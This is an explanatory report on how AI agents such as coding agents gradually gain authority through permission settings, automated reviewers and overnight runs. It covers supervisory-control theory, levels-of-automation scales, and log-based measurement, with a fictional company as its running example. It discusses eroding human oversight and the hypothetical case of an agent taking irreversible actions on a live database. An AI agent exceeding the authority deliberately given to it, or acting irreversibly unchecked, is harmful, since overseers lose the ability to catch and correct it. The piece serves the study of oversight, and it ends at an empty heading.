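# Measuring how AI agents gradually gain autonomy, and whether people still control them

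## What does it mean to supervise an AI agent, and what is autonomy creep?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. A chatbot answers a question about a customer database with text, while an agent built on the same language model can open the database, correct a record and email the customer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly defines agents as software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. Coding agents, which write, run and test software, are already part of many people's working week. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

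Anyone who uses an AI agent has to decide which of its actions need a person's approval. That approval is usually given through a permission prompt. A language model cannot run a command by itself. It writes a request, and the program around it checks the request before running anything. In the sequence Anthropic documents for developers, the program first blocks any action that a rule forbids. It then applies the session's permission mode, followed by a list of actions the user has allowed in advance. If none of these settles the request, the program pauses the agent and shows the command to the person, who can allow it, refuse it, or allow it and turn off prompts for such commands in the future.

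How often Claude Code stops for a person's approval depends on its permission mode. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A second mode allows file edits without approval, "auto mode" has another model make the decision, and a bypass mode removes nearly every prompt. In current versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode unless someone has chosen a different mode.

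### Supervisory control and its five roles

The person who answers the prompts is a supervisor, a job engineers were studying decades before language models existed. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes, while the system does the moment-to-moment work. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, traces the idea to a problem in space flight. Signals to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer it in real time. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed dividing control between the people on the ground and the computers on board.

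Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, took the term "supervisory control" from the way a manager works with staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back summaries of the results. In the strict sense of the term, the computer acts on new information with "only blanket authorization and adjustment from the supervisor". They also accepted that, as a consequence, the supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it, which matters a great deal for AI agents.

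Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five roles: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. For example, at Pellworth, a fictional company that sells appointment-booking software to clinics, a senior engineer named Marit starts supervising a coding agent in January. She plans by deciding that the agent will move appointment reminders to a new messaging service and must leave patient records alone. She teaches by writing this down as instructions and setting the permission rules. While the agent works, she monitors it by reading the commands and file changes as they appear. When it begins to edit the live system's settings, she intervenes by stopping it and either correcting the instructions or making the change herself. Afterwards she learns that the agent confused two databases with similar names, so she adds a warning to the project's instruction file and plans the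 next task differently.

The roles operate on different timescales. Monitoring repeats at very short intervals, an intervention leads back to teaching, and learning feeds into planning only after a long delay. Permission prompts serve only monitoring and intervention, so counting them misses much of what a supervisor does. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) found that developers also control agents before the work starts, for instance by configuring how much autonomy the agent has, and afterward by reviewing the result.

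Sheridan's scheme was made for autopilots and industrial robots, and supervising software that chooses its own methods differs from it in some ways. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then had them draw their supervision as a diagram. Planning now included the first round of teaching, because a plan in ordinary language already serves as the agent's instructions. Some of the learning was stored in files that the agent reads next time, rather than in the supervisor's memory. Developers sometimes followed the work as it happened, but at other times they left the agent running and did something else ("I just watch YouTube," said one), which they regarded as a separate stage called waiting. They then reviewed the finished work, a check that Sheridan had counted as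 part of monitoring.

Online discussions among developers show a similar balance. In a sample of 30 Reddit threads, Park and colleagues marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review and 73 concerned monitoring. What people discuss may differ from how they spend their time, and the threads came from a set chosen because it was rich in such passages. Still, the counts fit what the developers did in the sessions.

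Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that something like this shift has to happen. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each message, she loses the benefit of having the agent. If she only reviews the general pattern occasionally, she discovers some harms after they have built up. They propose doing more of the supervision before the work, by setting rules and conditions under which the agent must stop and hand over, and more of it afterward, through inspection. Their argument against approving everything is persuasive, but their proposal doesn't cover actions that the rules failed to foresee and that nobody can undo by the time of the inspection.

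### What an agent can do, may do and does

An agent's autonomy can mean any of three things. Capability is what the agent could do if nothing restricted it. Granted authority is what it is allowed to do without asking. Exercised authority is what it actually does without a person making the decision.

An agent's capability does not determine its authority. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision. In their account, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day in the background unwatched. They also separate autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use. An account of granted authority should include both autonomy and tools, because permission to act without asking matters far more for an agent that holds the password to a live database than for a calculator.

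Agents can also work with less autonomy than they are able to handle. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across new model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models were only part of the cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. That interpretation is reasonable, though changes in the product or in the tasks people chose could also produce a smooth curve.

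A person can also give an agent far more authority than it uses, and may not notice. Suppose Marit allows the agent to run Python, a programming language, without asking, because the company's tests need it. A Python program can delete files, send data out or start other programs, so she has in effect allowed nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python that allow nearly as much. An agent may run only tests under such a rule for months, and its logs from that time would not show how much more it was allowed to do.

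The reverse case is harder to see from the settings. An agent that needs approval for every command has almost no authority on paper. But if the supervisor presses "yes" without reading, as people tend to after many prompts, the agent is in effect making the decisions. Its exercised authority has grown even though its permissions haven't changed.

### A year at Pellworth

In January Marit approves every command the agent runs. In March an urgent fault means she has to work in the live database, and she gives the agent a password to it to save time. The risk is small as long as she reads each command that uses the password.

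By April most prompts concern the same few test commands, and Marit permanently allows those. In May a colleague extends the permission to Python, since half the tests depend on it. In August the supplier offers an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. The team switches it on, partly because it checks every action and never gets tired, and partly because the remaining prompts come at bad moments. The agent now works for hours without stopping. In November a developer starts a long job before going home and finds it finished in the morning. By December the agent runs every night, and Marit reviews the changes after they are complete.

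Every step had a sensible reason, and real companies have taken similar steps. Anthropic first required users to enable auto mode, then made it the default. Nuro, a self-driving company, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, and they return finished work for review by morning.

The problem at Pellworth comes from how the steps combine. Marit shared the password in March because she was reading the commands, but by May she had stopped reading most of them. The team accepted the automated reviewer in August, when people were at their desks, but by December nobody was there at night. An agent can now act on a live clinic database overnight, checked only by a model that nobody at Pellworth has tested on the company's own systems. No one at the company proposed this arrangement, and Marit would probably have refused it if someone had requested it all at once in January.

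Autonomy creep is growth in an agent's granted or exercised authority through small steps, without a deliberate decision about the total. The definition concerns how the authority grew and leaves open whether the agent ends up with too much. A company could drift into an arrangement that turns out to be safe, but it would have no grounds for believing that it was.

A deliberate decision to delegate more differs from autonomy creep even when the resulting permissions are the same. Someone states everything the agent will be able to do, gathers evidence about that arrangement, and decides in advance what would reverse it. Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 had many of these features. Before the change, the company ran attack exercises, commissioned outside tests, analysed real sessions and carried out a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. It announced a starting date and included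 a fallback in which Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted work, but it raised the question explicitly and published its evidence.

A supplier's careful decision can still give a customer's agent a little more autonomy than it had before. Anthropic compared auto mode with the typical user clicking through prompts, but it could not know which passwords Pellworth had handed over in March. A user who never set a default sees a notice, and new sessions then start in auto mode. Users can also make the switch while answering a prompt. In some versions, one of the answers to a request for a single command is "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and turns on auto mode for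 the rest of the session.

Opinions differ on how much the total matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people rise with the control a user cedes to an agent. On that view, every step at Pellworth added some risk, and the steps together deserve more scrutiny than any single one. Anthropic, by contrast, defends auto mode on the grounds that an automated reviewer stops more dangerous commands than the people it replaces. Both can be right, because handing over a decision reduces safety only a little if the person was no longer really making it, but a good deal if they were. The effect of each step therefore depends on how much control the supervisor had before it, which the permission settings do not record.

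### In the loop and on the loop

Two common phrases seem to describe what supervising an AI agent means. A human in the loop must approve an action before it goes ahead, while a human on the loop can intervene in a process that otherwise continues. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the difference causally. The person in the loop is a necessary link in the chain that produces the result, while the person on the loop stands outside that chain and can prevent, modify or override the result. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this distinction and treats it as one of kind rather than degree. In practice, the two differ when the supervisor does nothing. The work stops if Marit ignores a permission prompt, but it continues if she ignores an agent that runs under automated review.

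One person can hold both positions at once. In December Marit is in the loop for finished changes, because nothing reaches customers until she accepts it. She is at best on the loop for the commands the agent runs overnight, while she is asleep. Pellworth can therefore truthfully say "We keep a human in the loop", but her review can't prevent the harm if a command deletes clinic records hours before she sees the finished work.

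Even when the decision is specified, "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position without saying what the person can do from it. Effective human control is a supervisor's ability to notice a bad action, understand it and change the outcome in time. Approval in the loop turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, and supervision on the loop relies on vigilance, which decays. Immanuel Barshi, writing about aviation, says effective supervision requires readiness to intervene, and adds that some designs do not make the need to intervene obvious. In both Gulf wars, operators monitored the Patriot missile system while it engaged ballistic missiles automatically, but it still fired on friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, which Hawley and colleagues attribute to misclassified tracks.

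Moving from in the loop to on the loop does not always weaken control. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps than beginners do but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on Anthropic's February study. They may have stopped giving routine approvals that no longer helped and turned their attention to where it was useful. The interruptions show that someone was watching, but counting them does not show whether they came at the right moments or how many bad actions users let through.

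## Where does an agent sit on the scales of automation?

"In the loop" and "on the loop" cover only two arrangements between a person and a machine, and engineers have long drawn finer distinctions. A level of automation is a step on a scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for classifying AI systems, traces such scales back to factories in the 1950s. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance and described ten ways to divide a decision between the operator and a computer.

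*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later gave the ten levels the wording most engineers know. The table shortens that wording and adds what a coding agent would do at each level.

| Level | What the computer does | What a coding agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing; the engineer writes the code |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | List every fix it can find |
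| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Propose three fixes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommend a fix, which the engineer makes |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Show a command and wait for a "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | Run the command after 30 seconds unless someone cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Run the command and display it |
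| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Run the command and record it in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer decides to | Report only the commands it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Work without reporting to anyone or taking instructions |

A permission prompt puts an agent at level 5. When Marit permanently allowed the test commands at Pellworth in April, those commands moved straight to level 7, skipping level 6, where she would have had a moment to object.

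From level 7 upward, the scale mostly stops measuring who decides. The agent acts without permission at levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in how much the person is told. That difference matters because a supervisor cannot correct an action she never learns of, but it makes the levels hard to tell apart. A command that appears among two thousand lines of output meets the definition of level 7, although Marit will find it only if she looks for it, as at level 8.

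### Separate levels for four stages

The ten-level scale gives a whole decision a single level, although much of the work comes before the choice. Parasuraman and colleagues split the process into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, so a machine can be highly automated in one and barely automated in another. A smoke alarm, for example, detects and interprets signs of smoke without help, but people choose how to respond and carry out the response.

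The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, given that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Porter and colleagues describe how engineers in European air traffic management later wrote numbered levels for every stage.

Suppose Marit asks her coding agent to find and fix the cause of a failing test of the appointment reminders. She scores the agent 0 if a person does the work, 1 if the agent does part of it, 2 if the agent does it but must wait for a person's approval, and 3 if the agent does it without waiting.

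| Stage | January, all commands | June, tests and Python | June, other commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Analysing it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Choosing an action | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Carrying it out | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In January the agent could read files freely but had to ask before running a test, its main way of finding out what was wrong, so it scores a 2 for acquiring information. It worked out the cause of the failure without consulting anyone. It then proposed a command and waited for Marit's approval, after which the program around it ran the command without further help. So the agent was already doing two of the four stages without waiting for Marit, even though she approved every command.

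The standing permissions took away Marit's part in choosing and also in gathering information, since a test is one way to gather it. They did not change the last stage, though Marit thought they did because they let the agent run commands. Other commands, such as installing a package of outside software, still need her approval, but that requirement is less secure than the table suggests because a Python program can install a package.

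The grades only put arrangements in order. The distance between a 2 and a 3 is undefined, so the half-point rise in the column average, from 2.5 for January to 3 for tests and Python in June, has no definite meaning.

### Final approval without the analysis

When an agent does the analysis, it can make most of the decision even if a person gives the final approval. Suppose clinics complain in June that patients are getting their reminders twice. The agent reads the logs and concludes that the program resends a message when the messaging service answers too slowly. It compares several fixes and proposes making the program wait longer. Marit sees a two-line change, passing tests and a short explanation, and she approves the fix.

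Marit made the final decision, but the agent had picked out the log entries, written the explanation and discarded the alternatives. One alternative was to number each message so that the service could drop duplicates. This would have taken longer to build but would also have worked during a network failure. Marit never heard of it, so as far as she could tell, her choice was between the agent's proposed fix and no fix.

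Mica Endsley and David Kaber's ten-level scale, which underlies *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), accounts for this problem by separating generating options from selecting one. At the level called "rigid system", the computer draws up a short list and the person must pick from it. The scale gives more weight to who controls the list than to who makes the selection, since it ranks this level as more automated than "blended decision making", where the computer picks an option but the person can substitute another, including one of their own.

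That seems right for coding agents. A permission prompt lets Marit refuse and type a different instruction, but she will do so only if she thinks of a different fix, which is less likely if she hasn't read the logs.

By December she approves finished changes in the morning. For anything that reaches customers, her agent still scores a 2 for choosing, as it did in January, even though one approval now covers a night's work instead of a single command. The scores for the four stages don't measure how much work each approval covers.

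### Scales made for AI agents

Several scales for AI agents borrow from the levels of driving automation, which the engineering body SAE International publishes as standard J3016. These levels run from 0 to 5 and, unlike older scales, specify the conditions under which a system may operate and who takes over when it fails. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. The same number can mean different things in different fields. Porter and colleagues point out that a level 3 ship, on one maritime scale, has no human fallback.

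If repeated blocks make the program turn to a person during one of Pellworth's nightly runs, it has to wait until morning for an answer. The pause is harmless if the agent has stopped between two tests, but it may cause harm if the agent has stopped halfway through changing a database.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to grade an agent's autonomy from 0 to 5. The paper also grades the agent's efficacy (how far it can affect the world), the complexity of its goals, and its generality (the range of tasks it can handle). These extra grades help describe what changed when Marit shared the password in March. The agent's efficacy rose sharply, but its autonomy stayed the same because she still approved every command.

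Porter and colleagues object that this autonomy grade merges freedom from intervention with freedom from oversight. A system may need little intervention and still require constant monitoring, for instance because the law demands it. Their framework rates systems from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, with separate scales for intervention and oversight. In January the Pellworth agent needed frequent intervention to get anything done (intervention level 1), and Marit watched it continuously (oversight level 0). By December it needs only occasional intervention, even on long jobs (level 4), and she checks the work at the end of each one (level 3). The drawback of this detail is that few agents will have the same ratings, because six levels on eight dimensions allow nearly 1.7 million combinations.

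*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* starts from the person instead, and names its five levels after the user's role:

- An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares both planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any point.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does most of the tasks.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve, such as a missing password, or needs consent for a consequential action.
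- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop, but has no other influence.

To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, Feng, McDonald and Zhang take one agent, with the same model and tools, through the same request at all five levels. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator does the research and asks the agent for summaries, while an observer receives a finished report. Pellworth's arrangement in January does not fit any one role. It required approval before every action, as at the operator level, but the agent did the planning, as it does for a consultant or an approver.

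Feng, McDonald and Zhang also propose a test for assigning levels. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help, then allows approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent completes enough of the tasks. The least involvement that suffices sets the level. An agent would fail the first round if its design makes it stop for approval or if it isn't capable enough to finish alone. The result therefore mixes the design choice with capability, although the three researchers set out to keep them separate.

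Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use two scales for this reason. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil, where reviewers have to decide what each AI system may do. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5, the Allowed Autonomy Levels:

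| Level | Nickname | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Carry out the task, calling the agent for single steps |
| A2 | Instructions on | Ask for advice, then decide and act themselves |
| A3 | Eyes on | Supervise an agent that acts |
| A4 | Mind on | Set goals and limits, without approving steps |
| A5 | Mind off | Set policy |

Reviewers first assess capability, which sets the highest level they can allow. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and if it isn't, they consider a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign.

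Two systems in use at the company run one level below the highest they could. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because a bad repair can corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at A3 but only gives advice, because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo.

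### Objections to levels

The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) rejected levels of autonomy altogether. Its task force reviewed many studies of them funded by the Department of Defense, and concluded that levels gave designers little help and were even "counter-productive". The task force supported autonomy, and complained that the armed forces used too little of it. One of its objections was that levels wrongly suggest a vehicle can stay at a single level for a whole mission. In practice, many functions run at once, and each can divide the work between person and computer differently.

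Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a working group's report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. According to the report, several airlines first defined rigid levels of cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy. They gave these up after using them in training and in flight, because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. Similarly, a user of a coding tool can combine a permission mode, a list of allowed commands and an automated reviewer in many ways, and no single number describes the result.

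Scoring each stage and each kind of command separately, as Marit did, answers much of this objection. Jamieson and Skraaning argue, though, that the more finely researchers divide a scale, the more it describes one particular system and the less useful it is for designing the next one. That is a serious drawback for a designer, but a supervisor who wants to know whether her agent has more authority than it had in January needs a description of that particular system.

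The word "level" also suggests that moving up is progress. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), quote the Defense Science Board's complaint that developers had turned descriptions from the 1970s into roadmaps. They add that the levels are not reliably in order, because autonomy can mean either self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). People over-trust a machine when they give it more freedom than its abilities justify. They can also underuse a capable machine, as NASA did with its early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers micromanaged because a failure would have cost so much.

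The same ordering problem occurs in software. A scale based on approval ranks an agent that runs tests without asking on an isolated copy of a database above one that asks before every command on the live database, although the first can do far less damage. Porter and colleagues also warn against mistaking a low level of automation for low risk.

Zheng and colleagues avoid some of this. They expect most systems to stay between A1 and A3, and they let a company move a system down as well as up without reassessing its capability. Yet they also describe the oilfield adviser as built for "incremental autonomy advancement", which suggests that systems are meant to move up the levels. Their procedure also makes it easy to raise a system's level. The safeguard against autonomy creep is the question about acceptable risk, so someone has to ask it again every time a system changes level.

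Critics also say the scales neglect teamwork. The Defense Science Board thought that levels drew too much attention to the computer and too little to its collaboration with the person supervising it. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that members of a team must be able to observe, understand and predict one another. They call machines that prevent this "strong silent automation", a phrase borrowed from their co-author David Woods.

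Two coding agents can both be at level 7 and differ greatly in this respect. One might announce what it is about to change, flag what it is unsure of and pause at sensible points, while the other produces pages of output and a cheerful summary. Marit is much more likely to stop a mistake by the first agent. The five user roles partly answer the criticism, since a consultant, for example, must have a way to give detailed feedback. But a role describes what the design offers the user, so Marit counts as an approver whether or not she reads what she approves. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the problems they leave open.

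### The case for keeping levels

Kaber has defended levels against such criticism. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he argues that levels are handy, that researchers have nothing better to offer designers, and that the adoption of the driving levels shows that levels are valuable. He accepts that predictions based on levels have been unreliable, and he wants finer scales. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of a better theory doesn't make a poor one accurate. They note that the driving levels leave out automatic emergency braking. They also report that when a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated drilling asked whether anyone found levels useful, nobody said yes.

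Evidence from one control room is limited, but Jamieson and Skraaning still have the stronger argument about design. An engineer needs to know how people will perform with a given system, and that takes experiments, not the definitions in a scale.

Levels are easier to defend as a shared language. Porter and colleagues list many faults in levels but accept that they have helped people from different fields compare systems and plan. Zheng and colleagues chose a small number of levels with plain nicknames because lawyers and risk managers have to use them as well as engineers. A company can require a special review before any agent goes above A3, but it would struggle to base such a rule on a chart with eight axes.

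### What a scale can reveal about gradual change

Under a rule like that, one of the changes at Pellworth would trigger the review, because the December night runs moved the agent from A3 to A4. They are A4 because nobody approves the steps and some of them may be irreversible.

Most of the earlier growth would not change the level, because A3 is broad. It covers actions that a person approves, that someone can reverse, or that have some other safeguard. When Marit approved every command in January, the agent was at A3. An agent that changes code without asking in June can also be at A3, since Zheng and colleagues count changes saved in a version-control system as reversible. The permission for Python also allowed irreversible actions, but a reviewer who scored it by its purpose, running tests, would have left the level unchanged.

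A scale of autonomy alone would also miss the password Marit shared in March. A proposal by Feng, McDonald and Zhang might catch it. An outside body would issue each agent a certificate stating the highest level at which it may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed, for example when it gained a tool that can manipulate a database. But somebody has to report the change, and Marit, who shared the password in a hurry, might not have done so.

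Scoring the agent every month on the same scale would help, provided the scores are consistent. If a new reviewer scores differently, the agent can appear to have changed, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet examined how much judgements about levels vary. Reviewers also score the agent's autonomy as its owners intend it. Porter and colleagues ask for the level that fits a system as people mean to deploy it, and an Allowed Autonomy Level is by definition a permission. After Marit stops reading the prompts in May, every command that needs her approval still scores a 2 for choosing. Regular scores can therefore show growth in the authority people grant the agent, but someone has to examine the records of its work to find out how much authority it exercises.

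## How can the growth of an agent's authority be measured?

Evidence about an agent's authority comes from three sources. The code and settings around the agent show what people allow it to do. Logs show what it does and how often a person steps in. Ratings of whole tasks show whether a person or the agent led the work.

### Code and settings

An inspector can assess an agent's autonomy without running it by reading its orchestration code, the program around the model that handles its requests. This costs less than a live test and can't cause an accident. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications this way, all of which use AutoGen, a free framework for building agents. They graded each application on five attributes, with three levels for each. Actions and environment determine the agent's impact, and the other three attributes concern oversight.

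| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container, sealed off from the rest of the machine | The internet and the machine itself |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of steps | A flexible sequence with a maximum length | No maximum length |
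| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

Inspectors can often read a grade from a single line of code. AutoGen developers set how often an agent waits for human input to "always", "terminate" or "never", and each setting corresponds to a grade. Another line turns off the container, which puts the environment in the highest grade.

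Eight of the ten applications could run any code, and seven were scored as never consulting the user. All ten kept some kind of log. Three researchers graded the applications, and the team measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools that don't appear in AutoGen's settings. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness, because a supervisor most needs to know what the agent can do.

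The grades also don't show when sub-agents in the same application behave differently. In the application Dream Team, one sub-agent consults a person but the sub-agents that carry out the work do not, and the application scored as never consulting the user. GraphRAG has a similar design but scored as always consulting. The "always" setting can also mislead an inspector. If the developer has supplied an automatic reply, the agent asks the user, waits a while and then continues, which is closer to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale than to level 5.

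At Pellworth, these grades would show only part of the growth in the agent's authority that year. In January the agent could already run any command on a machine with internet access, so it would have started in the highest grade for both actions and environment. The database password that Marit shared in March could not raise either grade. Only the grade for human involvement would rise, from lower in January to middle in April, when she permanently allowed the test commands, and then to higher once the agent ran at night.

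Marit would learn more by keeping a dated copy of the settings each month and comparing it with the previous one. The comparison would show the new rule for Python in May, but it would show the password only if the copy included a list of the accounts and passwords the agent can reach.

She would also have to record the supplier's defaults. Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, although one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default and ran code outside the container. When Anthropic changed its default in August, the settings files of users who had never chosen a mode stayed the same. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. A user's settings file could therefore be identical in July and November, even though the agent asked for approval far less often in November.

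Users had also loosened the settings themselves. Anthropic reports that nearly half of users had a standing rule for shell commands in June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which has almost no permission prompts. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

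These numbers are good evidence that people widely grant broad authority, but weaker evidence of how it grows. A user who clicked "don't ask again" even once is permanently counted in the 62%, so the measure can never fall for any one person. The bypass mode figure counts sessions, and a few heavy users could account for many of them. It also doesn't separate work on an isolated test machine, where bypassing prompts may be sensible, from work on a machine that holds live passwords.

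A settings file can also overstate an agent's current permissions. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, including Pellworth's rule for Python, so that such commands still go to the automated reviewer. The rule stays in the file and applies again when someone switches to another mode. If a developer at Pellworth returned to Manual mode to be more careful, the agent could again run Python with no check by a person or a model.

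### Usage logs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two kinds of logs. Claude Code logs cover whole sessions of that one product. The other logs come from the company's public API, which customers use to run their own agents. They cover thousands of different uses but show only single actions, which the researchers could not join into sessions.

For Claude Code, they measured the length of each turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The near-doubling to over 45 minutes described earlier was in the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, so tracking the median alone would have missed this increase. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable.

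The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that newcomers changed the mix of users, since the number of users had doubled by mid-February, and that people had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. Turn length also depends on factors that have little to do with authority. Turns get shorter when a model is faster or an agent divides the job among sub-agents, and longer when the task is more ambitious. One agent could spend 45 minutes running harmless tests, while another could delete a database in two seconds. Turn length mainly measures how long an agent works without a natural moment for someone to check it.

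A more direct sign of growing authority is the share of sessions in which users let the agent take every action without approval. It was roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% among those with 750. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a sign of accumulating trust, but adds that some people may simply have been adjusting a product that asked for approval by default. The heaviest users may also have wanted the agent to act more independently from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study in February had averaged about five a day. Following the same people over time would show how much of the difference comes from experience.

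#### Two readings of the interruptions

People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this increase as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. If this is right, the authority that agents exercised grew without an equal loss of human control.

The same numbers would appear if experienced users ran into more trouble. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. They also give the agent more room to go wrong before anyone sees the result. A beginner who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, but someone who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt. Part of the rise in interruptions may therefore come from users stopping actions they would previously have refused at the prompt.

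People's reasons for interrupting don't settle the question. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a harmful action, and it doesn't compare beginners with experienced users.

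Interruption rates also depend on whether they are counted per turn or per hour. Suppose a beginner's turns last one minute and an experienced user's last three. A beginner who interrupts 5% of turns then interrupts three times per hour of the agent's work, and an experienced user who interrupts 9% does so 1.8 times. The experienced user's rate is nearly twice as high per turn but 40% lower per hour. These turn lengths are invented, but they show why a rising rate per turn is weak evidence that people watch more closely.

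Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits with people stepping in mostly when something goes wrong, but their monitoring could also have become better targeted. Telling the two apart would require counting the bad actions in a sample of sessions and how many of them users stopped in time.

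The agent's own behavior also affects the figures. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 11% of the cases where it stopped itself, it did so to get approval or confirmation before acting. A new model that asks fewer questions would exercise more authority under the same permissions, so a log should record the model's version.

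#### Capability and use

Anthropic calls the autonomy that agents could handle but don't exercise a "deployment overhang". As evidence, it cites the smooth growth in run length and an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, 99.9% of Claude Code turns lasted less than about 42 minutes.

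Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly. METR's five hours are the time a person would need for the task, and the model may finish it much faster. METR's tests also involve no interruptions and no real consequences. The five-hour figure is based on a success rate of one half, and few people would leave an agent that unreliable alone with a live database. Some of the gap between capability and use is therefore ordinary prudence. The comparison does support the view that capability did not limit most sessions, but it doesn't show how much more authority would be safe.

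#### Other agents

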